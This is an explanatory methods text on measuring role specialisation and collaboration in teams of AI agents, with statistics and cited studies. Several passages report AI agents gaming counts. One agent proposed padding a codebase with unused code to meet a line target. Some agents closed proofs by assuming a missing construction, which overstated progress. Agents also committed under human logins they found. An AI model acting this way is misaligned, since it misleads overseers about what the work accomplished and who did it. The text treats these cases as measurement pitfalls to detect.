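| C | Donation page | 27 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 25% | 50% |
| D | Tracking | 0 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 20 | 55% | 37% |
| All | | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 100 | | |

B did what it said it would. A did hardly any outreach and spent most of its time on tracking, which D had claimed. As a result, D's coverage is only 37%, although D spent more than half of its effort on tracking.

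An observer needs both measures. C's follow-through of 25% makes it look unreliable, but it did half of all the work on the donation page, more than anyone else. Its follow-through was low because it did even more outreach. Conversely, if D had completed only one action all week, a tracking entry, its follow-through would be 100% and its coverage close to zero.

These figures count only completed actions. Suppose the log also contained 30 emails to donors that A tried to send but the mail server blocked. If the observer counted attempts too, A's follow-through would be 32 out of 50, or 64%. The team would still have received almost no outreach from A, but the observer should conclude that something prevented A from doing its job, not that A ignored it, so both figures are worth reporting. If an agent completed no actions, its follow-through is undefined, and "no completed work" is a more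 accurate entry than 0%.

### Comparing the match with chance

The declared roles match 2 + 16 + 10 + 11 = 39 of the 100 actions. The observer can judge whether 39 is high with a permutation test, which leaves the log unchanged and assigns the four declared roles to the four agents in all 24 possible ways. These assignments match 25 actions on average, because each action matches its agent's role in a quarter of them.

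The declared assignment matches 39 actions. Five of the 24 possible assignments, including the declared one, match at least that many, for a p-value of 5/24, or about 0.21. Randomly assigned roles would therefore fit the log at least this well about one time in five. The best assignment matches 65 actions, with A as the tracker, B as the designer, C as the outreach worker and D running the donation page.

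The team divided its labor, but not as declared. Agent C did 90% of the outreach without declaring it as its task. On average, the agents spent 69% of their actions on their most common task, but only 42.5% on their declared task.

Biologists have ways to measure specialization without declared roles. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasp colonies, uses two indices based on mutual information, each running from 0 to 1. They measure how well knowing the individual predicts the task and how well knowing the task predicts the individual. Both are about 0.4 for the fundraising team. They would be zero if all four agents split their time among the tasks in the same proportions.

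Such an index can also be high when one agent does nearly everything, as *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) warns. That paper divides the mutual information by the smaller of two entropies, which here would measure how widely the actions are spread over agents and over tasks. Suppose C did all the outreach, design and donation page work, 97 actions in total, and D did the only three tracking actions. The index would be 1, the highest possible score. The paper therefore adds a measure of utilization, the entropy over agents divided by its maximum possible value, which would be about 0.1 in this case, compared with 0.96 for the original team.

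In a permutation test with four agents, p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, even if every action matches the declared roles. With three agents, the minimum is 1/6, so the test can't reach the customary threshold of 0.05. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that a test that goes through every arrangement can't produce a p-value of zero. A team of 27 agents has far too many arrangements to list, so the observer can draw B of them at random, count the number b that match at least as well as the declared one, and use (b + 1)/(B + 1) as the p-value, a correction that *permApprox* (2026) also recommends.

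A standard test that treated the 100 actions as independent would give a much smaller p-value. But the actions are not independent, since all 15 of A's tracking entries might follow from one decision to start a spreadsheet. Such a test would also test only whether the agents worked differently from one another, regardless of the roles they had declared.

The result depends somewhat on how the observer measures the match. Counting matched actions gives C twice as much influence as anyone else, because C did twice as much. If the observer uses average follow-through instead, four of the 24 assignments match the log at least as well as the declared one, and p falls to about 0.17. The observer should choose one measure before seeing the data. Neither p-value shows that the declarations had no effect. B may have stuck to design because it had claimed that role, and a test on four agents could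 easily fail to detect such an effect.

### Shared accounts and uneven actions

Logs often record work under an account rather than an agent. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents write a computer-checked proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory. Agents generated all the code, but 83.3% of the 2,778 commits appeared under human accounts. Early in the project, agents running on the researchers' own computers used whatever login they found there. Only 28.4% of the commits showed any sign of an agent, even counting those that named one as co-author.

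Classifiers can recover some of this information. The one in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) identified which of five coding products had submitted a pull request, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.2%. But those products had different habits, such as Codex's multiline commit messages, so telling apart four copies of one model on a shared account could be much harder. Giving each agent its own login from the start is better. If it is too late for that, the observer can calculate follow-through twice, once crediting all the unattributed work in a role to the agent that declared that role and once crediting none of it.

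Even a log with separate identities can credit the wrong agent. While developing their cooking game, Mao and Perrault found that their software credited an agent with adding an onion to the pot whenever the number of onions in the pot rose, even if a partner had added it while the agent was still walking there. They fixed this by also requiring that the agent's own onion had left its hands. A fundraising log has the same weakness if it credits whoever is in charge of the donation page with every change to the page.

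Actions also differ in size. A's two outreach actions might be agreements with large donors, while C's 27 might be form emails. If each of A's two actions counted as ten, A's follow-through would rise from 10% to 53% and the p-value would fall to 0.125. So the observer needs to choose weights in advance and report whether the conclusion holds without them. Weighting by time or amount of text is easy but favors slow or wordy agents.

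An agent can also raise a count without doing useful work. The students in Pinto and colleagues' study had to produce at least 100,000 lines of code. The three teams that reached this target did so with generated code that their applications never used, and in one case the agent proposed the padding. The researchers noticed files that repeated the same few lines thousands of times, then searched every project for duplicated code and for files that no part of the application could reach.

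Counts of pull requests and lines of code have a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that asked its developers to double their output of pull requests. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But none of the paper's checks measured what the extra code accomplished. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) suggests treating a jump in code volume as a reason to investigate, not as a goal.

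A falling count of unfinished work can also overstate progress. At one point in Lu and colleagues' project, only one explicit placeholder for a missing proof remained, but 114 of the 283 target statements were not fully formalized. Some agents had finished their proofs by assuming that a required construction existed, so it still had to be supplied elsewhere in the argument.

### Roles that change hands

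Totals for a whole project can hide a real division of labor. Suppose agent A does all the outreach in the first week while agent C does all the tracking, and they swap in the second. Both look like generalists in the two-week totals. The observer can avoid this by making a separate table for each period, starting a new period whenever the chat shows a handover.

If nobody announced the handover, the order of each agent's actions may reveal it. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* simulates individuals that choose between foraging and nursing, and measures how much they stick to one task with

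D = q̄ / (p₁² + p₂²) − 1

where q̄ is how often individuals repeat their previous task, and p₁ and p₂ are the overall frequencies of the two tasks. If both tasks are equally common, D is 0 when individuals choose at random and 1 when they never switch. A and C switch only once each, so their D would be close to 1.

But D would also be close to 1 if A and C never divided the work, and both did outreach in the first week and tracking in the second. The weekly tables would show which happened.

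### Work that consists of talking or waiting

A coordinator's work consists mostly of messages, so an observer has to count those messages as work. Luthra and colleagues' audit offers a way to do this by coding ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It merges a repeated contribution into its first appearance, so a coordinator that sends the same reminder 40 times gets credit once. It then links decisions to the file edits that carried them out, and counts a link only if at least two of three verifiers, all copies of the same model, accept it.

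By this method, about half of the team's decisions incorporated input from another participant. For a declared coordinator, the observer could count how many of the coordinator's decisions teammates acted on. This count may still give the coordinator too much credit, because a teammate might have been about to do the same thing anyway.

Timing is weaker evidence of coordination. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues count how often one contributor acts within a set time after another. On Wikipedia, an edit made soon after another may well be a response to it. But in a team where every agent acts every few seconds, nearly every action would closely follow another agent's, even if the agents all ignored one another.

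A reviewer that correctly approves good work makes no edits, so the absence of edits doesn't show whether it did its job. The log can at least show whether the reviewer opened the file before approving it. To find out whether the reviewer can catch mistakes, the observer could plant a few known errors in a test run and count how many it finds.

Waiting is even harder to interpret. In Mao and Perrault's games, one agent that waited was leaving its partner to do the cooking, while others were letting apples regrow. If an agent declares "I will send the emails once the donation page is live," the observer can check whether it sends them when the page goes live. Until then, the observer should code the time as waiting rather than inactivity. If the page never goes live, the observer can't tell from the log whether the agent would have sent the emails, and someone would have to rerun the test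 with a working page.

### Merged code in Anthropic's groups

Software can calculate some measures of collaboration from artifacts, without a human coder. Anthropic used two such measures for groups of agents building a fantasy game. One is the merge fraction, the share of a group's pull requests merged into the shared code by the end of the run. It separates proposed work from accepted work, as the outcome codes do for the fundraising team.

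For each agent, Anthropic also calculated code sharing, which is the proportion of a file written by other agents, averaged over the files the agent worked on. The average gives more weight to files the agent wrote more of. An agent that works only on files nobody else touches scores 0, and one that wrote a tenth of every file it touched scores 0.9. Anthropic reports the median agent's score for each run.

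A high merge fraction with little code sharing, as in the groups running on Claude Opus 4.8, fits both a division of labor in which each agent builds its own part and duplication of work. For example, two agents could each write a combat system in their own files, and both would score 0 for code sharing. Telling these cases apart would require looking at what the files do. The median could also fail to show a few agents that spend the whole run combining the others' work.

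Neither measure counts work that produces no code, such as testing the game or giving instructions, so a diligent play tester might not appear in either. A merge also shows only that a change was accepted, and even the groups that merged most of their changes produced bad games. To test whether agents kept to their assigned roles, Anthropic could sort the merged changes by subject and compare each agent's share of each subject with its assigned team.

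### Repeated, solo and swapped runs

To tell whether a division of labor is stable, the observer needs more than a single log and has to repeat the run with fresh memory files and the same prompts. The team may divide its work every time but with different agents in each role from run to run, which is likely if the agents are copies of one model. In that case the observer can say that the set-up tends to produce specialists, but not that agent C is an outreach specialist.

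Repeated runs also lower the smallest p-value the permutation test can produce. Two independent runs of the four-agent team allow 24 × 24 = 576 combined arrangements, so the minimum falls to about 0.002. If the agents keep their memories between runs, the second run is not independent, and it tests whether agents keep the roles they had in the first.

To learn whether the agents depend on one another, the observer can repeat Mao and Perrault's solo test, giving each agent the whole task with the team's tools and total budget. If C raised as much money alone as the team did, the division of labor might still be real, but the team's results would not depend on it.

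Neither test shows whether declaring a role changes anything. To find out, the observer can run the team many times and randomly assign which agent posts which declaration. If C does most of the outreach whatever it has declared, something else, such as its model or tools, explains why. If outreach goes to whichever agent claimed it, the declaration matters. The observer can also compare how much outreach B, C and D do when A claims it and when nobody does, since a declaration may work mainly by keeping teammates from doing the same work.

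Removing declarations altogether is riskier because it may also remove other information. Yang and colleagues found that deleting role prompts also cut off the evaluator's hints. Similarly, the message "I will handle outreach, the donor list is in the shared folder" contains both a role and the list's location, so the version without the role should still say where the list is.

An assigned role can combine a title with tools or instructions, and each of these needs a separate test. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* found that GPT-4o-mini benefited from a capability attached to its role only when the capability came with a procedure to follow. A tool that only described the dataset did not have the same effect. The experiment measured answer quality, so a researcher would still need activity logs to tell whether the procedure also changed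 which agent did which work.
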